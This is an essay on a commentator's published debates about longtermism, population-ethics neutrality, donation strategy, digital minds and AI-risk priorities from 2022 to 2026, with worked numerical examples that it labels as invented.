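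This rests on the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person to the population is in itself neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it is that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Plant wrote that the intuition, if correct, would present "a severe challenge to longtermism", since we would be indifferent to whether happy future generations come to exist.

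In an October 2023 reply, Malde accused Plant of misrepresenting MacAskill. The disputed remark is in the part of the review that summarizes the book, but MacAskill holds that someone who accepts neutrality should still care about the quality of the future, though less about its length. Malde agreed with MacAskill and named climate change, institutional design and AI alignment as work that would remain important.

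Plant replied in the comments that the remark was his own assessment, and that he and MacAskill did not disagree. Neutrality weakens the case for longtermism without destroying it. But Plant called preventing existential risk so that many happy generations can exist the movement's "cause du jour", and neutrality reduces or removes the value of doing so. Malde thought the remark's placement still implied that it was MacAskill's view. The review's summary contains other comments that are plainly Plant's, so the charge of misrepresentation is weak, and it is less interesting than the disagreement about what follows from neutrality.

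The following example is invented and comes from neither Malde nor Plant. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the coming dangers. If it does, 10¹² more people will live, each with 50 units of wellbeing. The 8 billion people alive now also have 50 units each at stake. The first of three possible projects cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The second raises the wellbeing of all future people by 1% if humanity survives. The third cuts by one percentage point the chance that a dictatorship, or an AI with bad goals, takes permanent control and leaves all those future people with 25 units each instead of 50. The table gives the expected gain in units, leaving out any effect of the second and third projects on people alive now.

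| Project | Totalism | Neutral about adding people | Narrow person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk by one point | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Raise future wellbeing by 1% | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |
| Cut the risk of a bad lock-in by one point | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |

The first row supports Plant. Someone who moves from totalism to neutrality loses more than 99% of the value of preventing extinction. What remains is worth as much as raising the remaining wellbeing of everyone alive by 1%, so work on extinction has to compete with ordinary near-term projects, which was Lifland's worry. The other two rows support Malde. Improving the future is worth exactly as much to someone who is neutral as to a totalist, and someone who is neutral should value either of these projects at more than sixty times as much as preventing extinction. (None of this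 takes account of cost. Raising everyone's wellbeing by 1% for the rest of history may be far harder than cutting the risk of extinction by a point.)

The third row is the basis for Malde's claim that work on AI remains a priority even without totalism. He told Plant that existential risk covers more than extinction, and gave the example of an authoritarian state using powerful AI to control the world. Accepting neutrality would therefore shift some longtermist resources from risks that are purely risks of extinction (he tentatively suggested engineered pandemics) to risks of vast suffering, for instance from misaligned AI or among digital minds. Malde thought this adjustment too mild to call a severe challenge. He is right if AI catastrophes mostly leave people alive in a bad world. If misaligned AI would kill everyone, work to prevent it belongs in the first row and loses as much value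 as any other work against extinction.

The claim that adding a person to the world is neutral in value faces a difficulty. Suppose adding Bob leaves the world exactly as good as before, whether he lives at 10 units of wellbeing or 20. The two worlds with Bob must then be equally good, even though he is better off in one of them. A defender of neutrality can avoid this by saying that a world with Bob is neither better than a world without him, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Malde's answer to Plant needs some such version of neutrality, one that still ranks futures by how well people live in them.

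### How many philosophers accept it

Plant wrote that many philosophers think the intuition of neutrality is approximately correct, and cited two, Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts. Malde replied that two is not many. He knew of three supporters, and named eight philosophers who reject the view or seem on balance to be against it, including Parfit and Peter Singer. He added that the 28 people who had said publicly that they did not find the repugnant conclusion problematic were each "probably" against it too. But according to Plant's review, those people had agreed only that implying the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, and someone who accepts neutrality could agree with that.

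Plant replied with seven names and said that, in his experience of philosophy seminars, a large minority favored person-affecting views, far more than favored totalism. He argued that philosophers would hardly argue so strenuously against a view that nobody held, but added that counting heads is a poor way to settle philosophical questions. Malde agreed, but said he thought Plant had started the head count. Neither had a survey of philosophers, so it remained unclear whether neutrality is a fringe view, as Malde believed.

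Malde cited evidence that people generally think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. He also doubted that many would call it neutral to create someone certain to suffer lifelong agony. That example counts against neutrality about every life, but Narveson's slogan is only about happy ones. *Against neutrality about creating happy lives* identifies a problem for the narrower version too. If the suffering in a miserable life is a reason not to create it, the suffering in a happy life ought to count against creating it too. But if the happiness counts for nothing, it can't outweigh even a few bad days, and creating almost anyone would be wrong.

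### Angela, Bob and the landmines

Plant also denied that we can make future people's lives go better. Suppose a policy means that Angela never exists and Bob exists instead. Never existing isn't worse for Angela, because there is no Angela for it to be worse for, and Plant thought that existing isn't better for Bob either. This matters because of the non-identity problem: almost anything we do changes who meets whom and when they have children, so over a long enough period it replaces everyone who would have existed. If Plant is right, we can't benefit anyone in the far future and can only swap some people for others.

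Malde was agnostic about whether existing can be better for a person than not existing, but he thought the question was irrelevant. He said he was not really interested in making future lives go better. He wanted to improve the future, which can be better without being better for anyone in particular. This view departs from the wording of MacAskill's third premise but keeps the part that longtermism needs.

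To show why he preferred this way of thinking, Malde imagined a policy of burying millions of landmines around the world, set to go off in 200 years, that would kill and maim people and leave children without parents. The policy would also change who is born, so its victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were still worth living, it would have made none of them worse off. On the view that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, burying the mines is not wrong. Malde made the same argument about emitting vast quantities of carbon dioxide. Totalism avoids both conclusions because it compares the total wellbeing in each future, regardless of whose it is. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which Malde quoted, philosophers who see a conflict here have most often given up the idea that a wrong act must make someone worse off.

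The landmine example is a strong objection to the narrow person-affecting view, which gives the zeros in the last column of the table. It is a much weaker argument for totalism, because one can think it wrong to make the future worse for whoever lives in it and still see no reason to bring more people into it. Someone could also say that the victims have a right not to be blown up, whatever brought them into existence. Malde suggested that philosophers' response to the non-identity problem might mean that most of them reject neutrality too. But his own defense of longtermism depends on people who care about the quality of the future regardless of who lives in it, while staying neutral about its size.

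In a section heading of his post, Malde called Plant's analysis "very one-sided", and he found it puzzling that a trained philosopher would leave out so much. Plant explained that he had been writing for other philosophers in an academic journal, with a limit of 1,500 words. He thought MacAskill had made a one-sided case, so he had deliberately given the other side to leave people who read both with a balanced picture. Malde conceded that his wording was unfair and that he should have framed the section differently, though he was still glad he had written it. He did not accept that MacAskill had been one-sided, because MacAskill explains neutrality, the non-identity problem and the repugnant conclusion in his book before arguing against them.

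### Whether anyone can shape the far future

Plant also thought the book lacked a convincing example of anyone shaping the far future, as longtermists want to do. MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant found this hard to believe because in other movements for rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. He guessed that any one group speeds up change by decades, and even 300 years, a generous figure, would be short on the book's million-year timescale. He argued that if others have failed to shape the far future, we should expect to fail too, unless something is different now.

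Malde complained that Plant had not engaged with MacAskill's arguments about slavery, but granted the point for the sake of argument. He thought the present was different because a community of people is now trying to influence the far future, and because humanity can now destroy itself, or come close to it, with nuclear weapons. He said engineered pandemics and AI might soon add to the danger.

The existence of a community shows that people are trying, but so were the abolitionists. The power to destroy humanity is much better evidence, because extinction would last and nobody would later have brought about the same future anyway. But this evidence concerns the project in the first row of the table, which is worth least to someone who accepts neutrality. Malde's answer to Plant on neutrality relied on improving the quality of the future, where the historical record matters most. To answer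 both objections at once, he needs a way to make the future lastingly better or worse while people survive in it. The best candidate he gave is permanent control by an AI, or by a state that has one, but this has no precedent.

Plant also doubted that we live at the hinge of history, a uniquely pivotal time, and noted that MacAskill had argued against the idea elsewhere. Malde was unsure, but replied that if the pivotal time is still to come, longtermists should save money, build a movement and do research until it arrives, as he had advised patient donors to do in 2021. His reply preserves longtermism as a view about what matters, but it doesn't show that people will be able to steer events when the time comes.

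### A society of longtermists

Plant thought it unclear what longtermism would change. He argued that the book's priorities, such as AI, pandemics and war, were already worth caring about, and that the release of GPT-4 after the book's publication had made advanced AI "a very present concern". He also argued that the three premises do not establish a priority. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them and we can make their lives go better, but nobody concludes that they are a key moral priority. To make the case, Plant thought, MacAskill would have to compare the far future with rivals such as global poverty and say how much priority it should get.

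Malde allowed that the book might be too vague about this, and suspected that MacAskill had done this on purpose. He thought society should ideally reorganize itself entirely around the far future. Schools would teach longtermism and everyone would choose a career on longtermist grounds. Virtually all machine-learning researchers would work on alignment, and every philosopher would work on how to improve the far future. Governments would have departments for future generations, and people would save far more and do far more about climate change. There might even be widespread surveillance to stop humanity from destroying itself, though he was not sure this would be necessary or desirable. He did not expect such a society to neglect the poor, because letting people die in the streets would lead to revolts, and people in poverty can't do much for the future.

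He admitted that this was not feasible. It also fits badly with his post on misconceptions, where he presented longtermism as a claim about the next dollar or hour. The ten-thousandth philosopher working on the far future would presumably add little. A more modest answer to Plant, which also applied to Sam's 100-year planner, is that longtermism may change budgets more than priorities. In the invented example, the totalist should be willing to pay about 125 times as much to cut extinction risk by one percentage point as someone who counts only people alive today.

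## How he ranks AI risk, from late 2022 to 2026

By late 2022, Malde was giving all his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports several kinds of longtermist work. That December, in *Against philanthropic diversification* (JKM 2022), he argued that most people should likewise choose one charity. A small donor's gift rarely fills a charity's budget, so the last dollar does about as much good as the first. If you think The Humane League's campaigns for farmed animals are even slightly better than research by Faunalytics, every dollar you move to Faunalytics lowers the good you can expect to do. Splitting your donations makes you more confident that you did some good yourself, but Malde thought this put the donor's satisfaction ahead of the good of the world.

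He supported this with an example from a paper by Greaves, MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, in which a coin toss stands for our uncertainty. If you do nothing, the world is worth 10 units on heads and 0 on tails. Giving to Charity A makes it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, so you add 10 units for certain. Giving to Charity B makes it worth 10 + x on heads and 20 + x on tails, so you add x on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small, a donor who hates making little difference will choose A. But the world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 under A, and equally likely to be worth 10 + x or 20 + x under B. B's results are better by x, so choosing A is a mistake.

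The example shows what is wrong with choosing A to be safe, but it is a weaker argument against splitting the money. Giving half to each leaves the world at 15 + x/2 however the coin lands. B's average is higher, at 15 + x, but its worst result is much lower when x is small. A donor who is cautious about how the world goes, rather than about their own impact, could reasonably split the money. Malde's conclusion therefore holds only if the donor is neutral about risk, as he accepts, or gives too little to change the world's prospects much, as most donors do.

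Michael St Jules objected that donors may also be unsure which moral view is right. In his example, one project scores 4 on one view and −1 on another, a second project scores −1 and 4, and a third scores 1 on both. Splitting the money evenly between the first two scores 1.5 on both views, more than the third. Malde had said his instinct was to pick a single option that does fairly well on several views. He replied that this was a rough guide with many counterexamples, and that he would probably be indifferent between the first project, the second and any mixture of the two. That answer assumes that a point on one moral view is worth a point on the other, and St Jules doubted that such comparisons are often possible.

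Malde used the same rough guide to choose AI alignment over preventing engineered pandemics, because he thought alignment looked good on totalist, person-affecting and suffering-focused views alike. St Jules replied that a donor might do better on all these views by splitting money between the best other work on reducing extinction risk and groups that try to prevent vast suffering. He also calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant was about $8,200, so a gift to it may already support several projects. Malde agreed that this was relevant and realized that a fund covering several longtermist approaches might not be the best choice for someone with his views.

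### When reducing existential risk is worth so much

In 2023, a series of reports made Malde less sure that existential risk deserved this priority. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduced the CURVE series, which examined the common claims that people should maximize expected value and that doing so puts existential risk above everything else. In his review, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (JKM, 2023), Malde still accepted the first claim but questioned the second.

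He found the alternatives to expected value worse. Contractualism, which asks whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, can favor spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over almost certainly saving far more lives. He argued that risk aversion also leads to poor decisions and does not even avoid fanaticism. He also weighted moral theories by how likely he thought they were. If existential risk was hugely important under the theory he found most likely, it would dominate his giving.

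But one of the reports, by Arvo Muñoz Morán, found that this importance depends on some or all of three conditions. The first is that the value of the future grows fast, for instance because people settle other planets. The second is that humanity faces only a few dangerous periods, with low risk otherwise. The third is that the work reduces risk for a long time, though Muñoz Morán thought it unlikely to do so for more than 50 years. The second condition resembles the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Bernard examined in *Charting the precipice* (2023). Malde counted 18 premises that the hypothesis might need, all controversial to some degree, and thought it pretty unlikely that they all held. Another report, by Laura Duffy, suggested that if one counts only the next few generations, reducing existential risk may not be orders of magnitude better than the best work in other causes.

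Malde concluded that the case was starting to look fanatical. That should not trouble someone who is strictly neutral about risk, but it made him uncomfortable. He acknowledged that the criticism would be moot if fanaticism turned out not to be a problem.

He also saw a gap in the research. The reports dealt with preventing extinction, but in 2021 he had thought that survival was less likely to last than extinction. He wanted to know whether some work could instead move the world from one lasting state to another. One candidate was work on artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities that could give its makers immense power. He would prefer the United States to develop it before a totalitarian state did. The other was work on artificial sentience, which might spread quickly at whatever level of welfare it began with and might outlast humanity. If so, raising that level slightly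 at the start could matter for a very long time. He called this very speculative and said he would keep pointing people toward existential risk, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

### Digital minds and the vote against extinction work

The idea about artificial sentience became central to Malde's thinking in 2025. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from March 17 to 23, readers voted on whether extra effort does more good by making our extinction less likely than by raising the value of futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. Malde, posting as JackM, voted 36% disagree and said he could easily change his mind (*All of JackM's Comments + Replies*).

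He assumed that digital minds will probably account for most of the value of the far future because of what they may experience, which could be anything from very good to very bad. If people create them to use them, they may suffer. But people have come to care about more kinds of beings, and may come to care about these too. Malde had no clear view of which was more likely. Extinction would prevent both outcomes, so he put the expected value of avoiding it at close to zero. He thought that work to raise the moral status of digital minds, improve our understanding of consciousness or help AI go well would make the future better if we survive.

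Dylan Richardson did not see why suffering should be as likely as happiness. He suggested that a maximally useful mind, if it felt anything, might feel bliss at being useful. Malde pointed to factory farming and slavery, where the suffering comes from how people use others rather than from any wish to hurt them. Richardson replied that animals and slaves are badly suited to what people demand of them, whereas companies would design digital workers for their jobs, and a worker that had to be forced would be a flawed product. Malde answered that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether they are making a machine happy, and that productivity comes from computing power, algorithms and data. He speculated that success might make a machine happy, in which case one with an impossible task might suffer. Richardson agreed with much of this and finally estimated that suffering minds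 were at least half as likely as happy ones.

That disagreement is smaller than it appears, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose a future of happy digital minds is worth 100, a future of suffering ones −100 and extinction 0, with a 90% chance of survival. If happiness and suffering are equally likely, survival is worth nothing on average, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point gains nothing. Making happiness one point likelier, if we survive, gains 1.8. If suffering is half as likely as happiness, cutting extinction risk by one point gains about 0.33. Even if happiness is 95% likely, it gains only 0.9, half as much as making happiness one point likelier.

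So Malde needed a point of improvement to be achievable, but he did not need to think the odds were even. Many voters doubted that such an improvement was achievable. A commenter named Buck thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and Tremlett was unconvinced that anyone could do it. Tremlett also worried that a future he would have approved of a century ago might look bad to him now.

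Malde's vote was not a vote against work on AI risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that, under the debate's definitions, almost all such work counted as improving futures in which intelligent life from Earth survives, because AI that replaced humanity would itself be such life. William Kiely thought this was so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction that he ignored the definition when he voted. Tremlett then considered counting a takeover by AI with no moral value as extinction. Under that change, some alignment work would count as preventing extinction, and Malde's 36% would be harder to interpret.

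### Surviving and flourishing

In August 2025, Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) developed a similar position. In its introductory essay, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill treated the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how good the future is if we do. He counted permanent rule by a valueless AI as not surviving. If the chance of survival is 80% and the surviving future achieves 10% of what it could, making survival certain would add 2 points out of 100, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72. The second problem is then 36 times as large, though it may also be harder to solve.

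Malde added that survival might be bad, and thought that promoting flourishing was much more robustly good. He argued that the world today is probably worse than nothing, because animals greatly outnumber people and most of them may have bad lives. MacAskill agreed with the main point but not the example, because he expected digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone.

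Ben West thought the point became much more complicated in practice. Giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but could also immediately disempower humans, because digital beings would far outnumber them. He found it hard to think of anything that would robustly create flourishing, and said preventing extinction often looked like one of the most robust things to do. Malde replied that a world of happy digital beings could flourish even if they outnumbered and disempowered humans, and cited Peter Singer's statement that he would side with aliens who could be happier on Earth than humans.

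David Mathers found Singer's position chilling. Malde defended it as utilitarian reasoning, but said that he gave some weight to other moral views and would need to be very confident of the benefits before supporting anything that looked like an atrocity. He thought such confidence would be almost impossible in practice. That caution also weakens his reply to West. As Malde had told Richardson, we may not know whether digital beings are happy, or even conscious, so we may not know whether handing them the world would be good. A goal can be robustly good even when nobody has a robust way to reach it, and MacAskill accepted that any particular project might not be a robust way to reach such a goal.

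Malde's other criticism was that surviving this century is not enough. He argued that longtermists need existential security, a state in which existential risk is very low and stays low, and that humanity may be much further from that than from surviving the century. MacAskill answered that later risk lowers the value of surviving and of flourishing equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

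His answer is correct if nobody can change the later risk. Suppose that in his example, humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving later risks if it survives this century, and that the future is worth nothing if it doesn't survive them. Both gains shrink to a tenth of their size, and the gain from improving flourishing is still 36 times as large as the gain from improving survival. But if "survival" means getting through both stages, as Malde defines it, its chance is only 8%. Making it certain would add 9.2 points, against 7.2 for perfecting the future, which reverses the ranking.

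MacAskill had partly anticipated this. He thought work on later risk, such as helping people make wiser decisions, would look more like work on flourishing anyway. A commenter named Arepo gave settling other planets as a counterexample. MacAskill also expected the future to be very long if we survive the next century. He quoted Carl Shulman's argument that advanced technology could protect civilization from disease, war and misaligned AI, and that space settlement would limit the damage from any one disaster. If Shulman is right, there is little difference between survival and existential security.

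Malde suspected that a world that reached existential security would also be more likely to flourish, because reaching it should take a good deal of coordination. But he noted that mass surveillance under an authoritarian government might also achieve existential security. Two years earlier he had acknowledged that an ideal longtermist society might need widespread surveillance. Now he wanted safety that left the future open, much as MacAskill did.

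### Jobs at AI companies

At some point between March and August 2025, Malde defended 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at AI companies on its job board. He argued that someone would fill the jobs anyway, and that it was better for them to go to people who cared about safety. He thought a person could do tremendous good or tremendous harm at OpenAI.

Geoffrey Miller called it deeply unethical to advertise work on superintelligent AI, because its benefits were speculative and thousands of serious people had examined its dangers. Malde shared Miller's concern about the risk but did not want to stop AI development altogether, since safe AI might help with problems such as global health and animal welfare. He thought alignment was possible and was most hopeful about using advanced AI to oversee other AI, with each aligned system helping people align a more powerful one.

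Jason's objection was about honesty. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, which suggests that the work itself does good. If the real reason for taking a job is to keep out someone worse, applicants should know that, and Jason doubted that a public board could make it clear. He compared the listings to presenting a prison guard's job as a way to advance social justice while thinking prison work deplorable. Malde's argument about who fills the posts does not resolve this objection. The argument is also weaker for jobs that would attract careful applicants without the board, because listing them changes little.

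### Setting aside what we can't know

Malde returned to cluelessness between August 2025 and February 2026. He was responding to a proposal called bracketing, in which you set aside the effects of an action when you have no idea whether they favor it, and decide based on the rest. A donor could then fund mosquito nets for their immediate benefits without weighing the far future. Malde thought this solved the problem by ignoring it. He had thought the same of similar reasoning in 2021. In his view, anyone who ignores most of the expected consequences has given up either consequentialism or impartiality.

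Jesse Clifton did not think Malde's position unreasonable, but strongly felt that uncertainty about distant effects should not cancel our obligation to provide benefits we do know about. Anthony DiGiovanni conceded that bracketing is not orthodox impartial consequentialism, because it ignores some effects that do not exactly balance, and he gave it less weight for that reason. But he said that it still decides by consequences alone, and that it has an impartial reason for leaving some of them out, since they favor neither option.

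Malde preferred to look for work whose direct effects are larger in expectation than its indirect ones, so that we are not clueless about it. His example was raising the moral status of digital minds. Clifton replied that the proposal assumed no such work exists, and another comment argued that on a cosmic scale we should expect unintended effects to outweigh intended ones by default. Malde's example has this problem too, because better moral status could lead to legal rights, and if West was right about how those might affect human control, the side effects could be as large as the benefit.

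### Work and views in 2026

By 2026, Malde's paid work had moved toward AI, and he described himself as a specialist in its effects on the economy and labor market. He said he had worked on AI economic policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Windfall Trust. In 2024, the Center had listed his subjects as immigration and workforce policy. He argued in a March 2025 piece for the Center that expanding paid family leave was an investment in human capital, and he also helped produce recommendations for improving how states run unemployment insurance. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* says the Windfall Trust prepares governments and societies for AI's economic impact. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* argued that governments have no clear plan for large-scale disruption and offered the trust's collection of policies as a starting point.

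On the Forum, Malde disputed a post that called existential risk an extraordinary claim needing extraordinary evidence. He replied that existential risk is a concept rather than a claim, and that concern should depend on both the probability of a catastrophe and how much it would destroy. Some people put the risk at only 1% and are still extremely worried. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so his point holds even for someone who cares only about people alive now. His view of digital minds makes it harder for him to add the loss of the whole future to that figure, because if the future could as easily be terrible as wonderful, the astronomical stakes lie mostly in which of the two we get.

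Malde agreed that AI was the most important thing to think about, but was not convinced that the EA community had thought deeply enough about what to prioritize within it. He guessed that the Forum had declined because many of its most committed members had settled on AI extinction risk and gone elsewhere to discuss it. He was sympathetic to the view that improving the futures in which humanity survives may now matter at least as much as preventing extinction. Besides research on choosing causes, he was most interested in AI rights and the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. These two concerns may conflict, because if digital minds could vote, someone could win elections by making the most copies of a loyal one.
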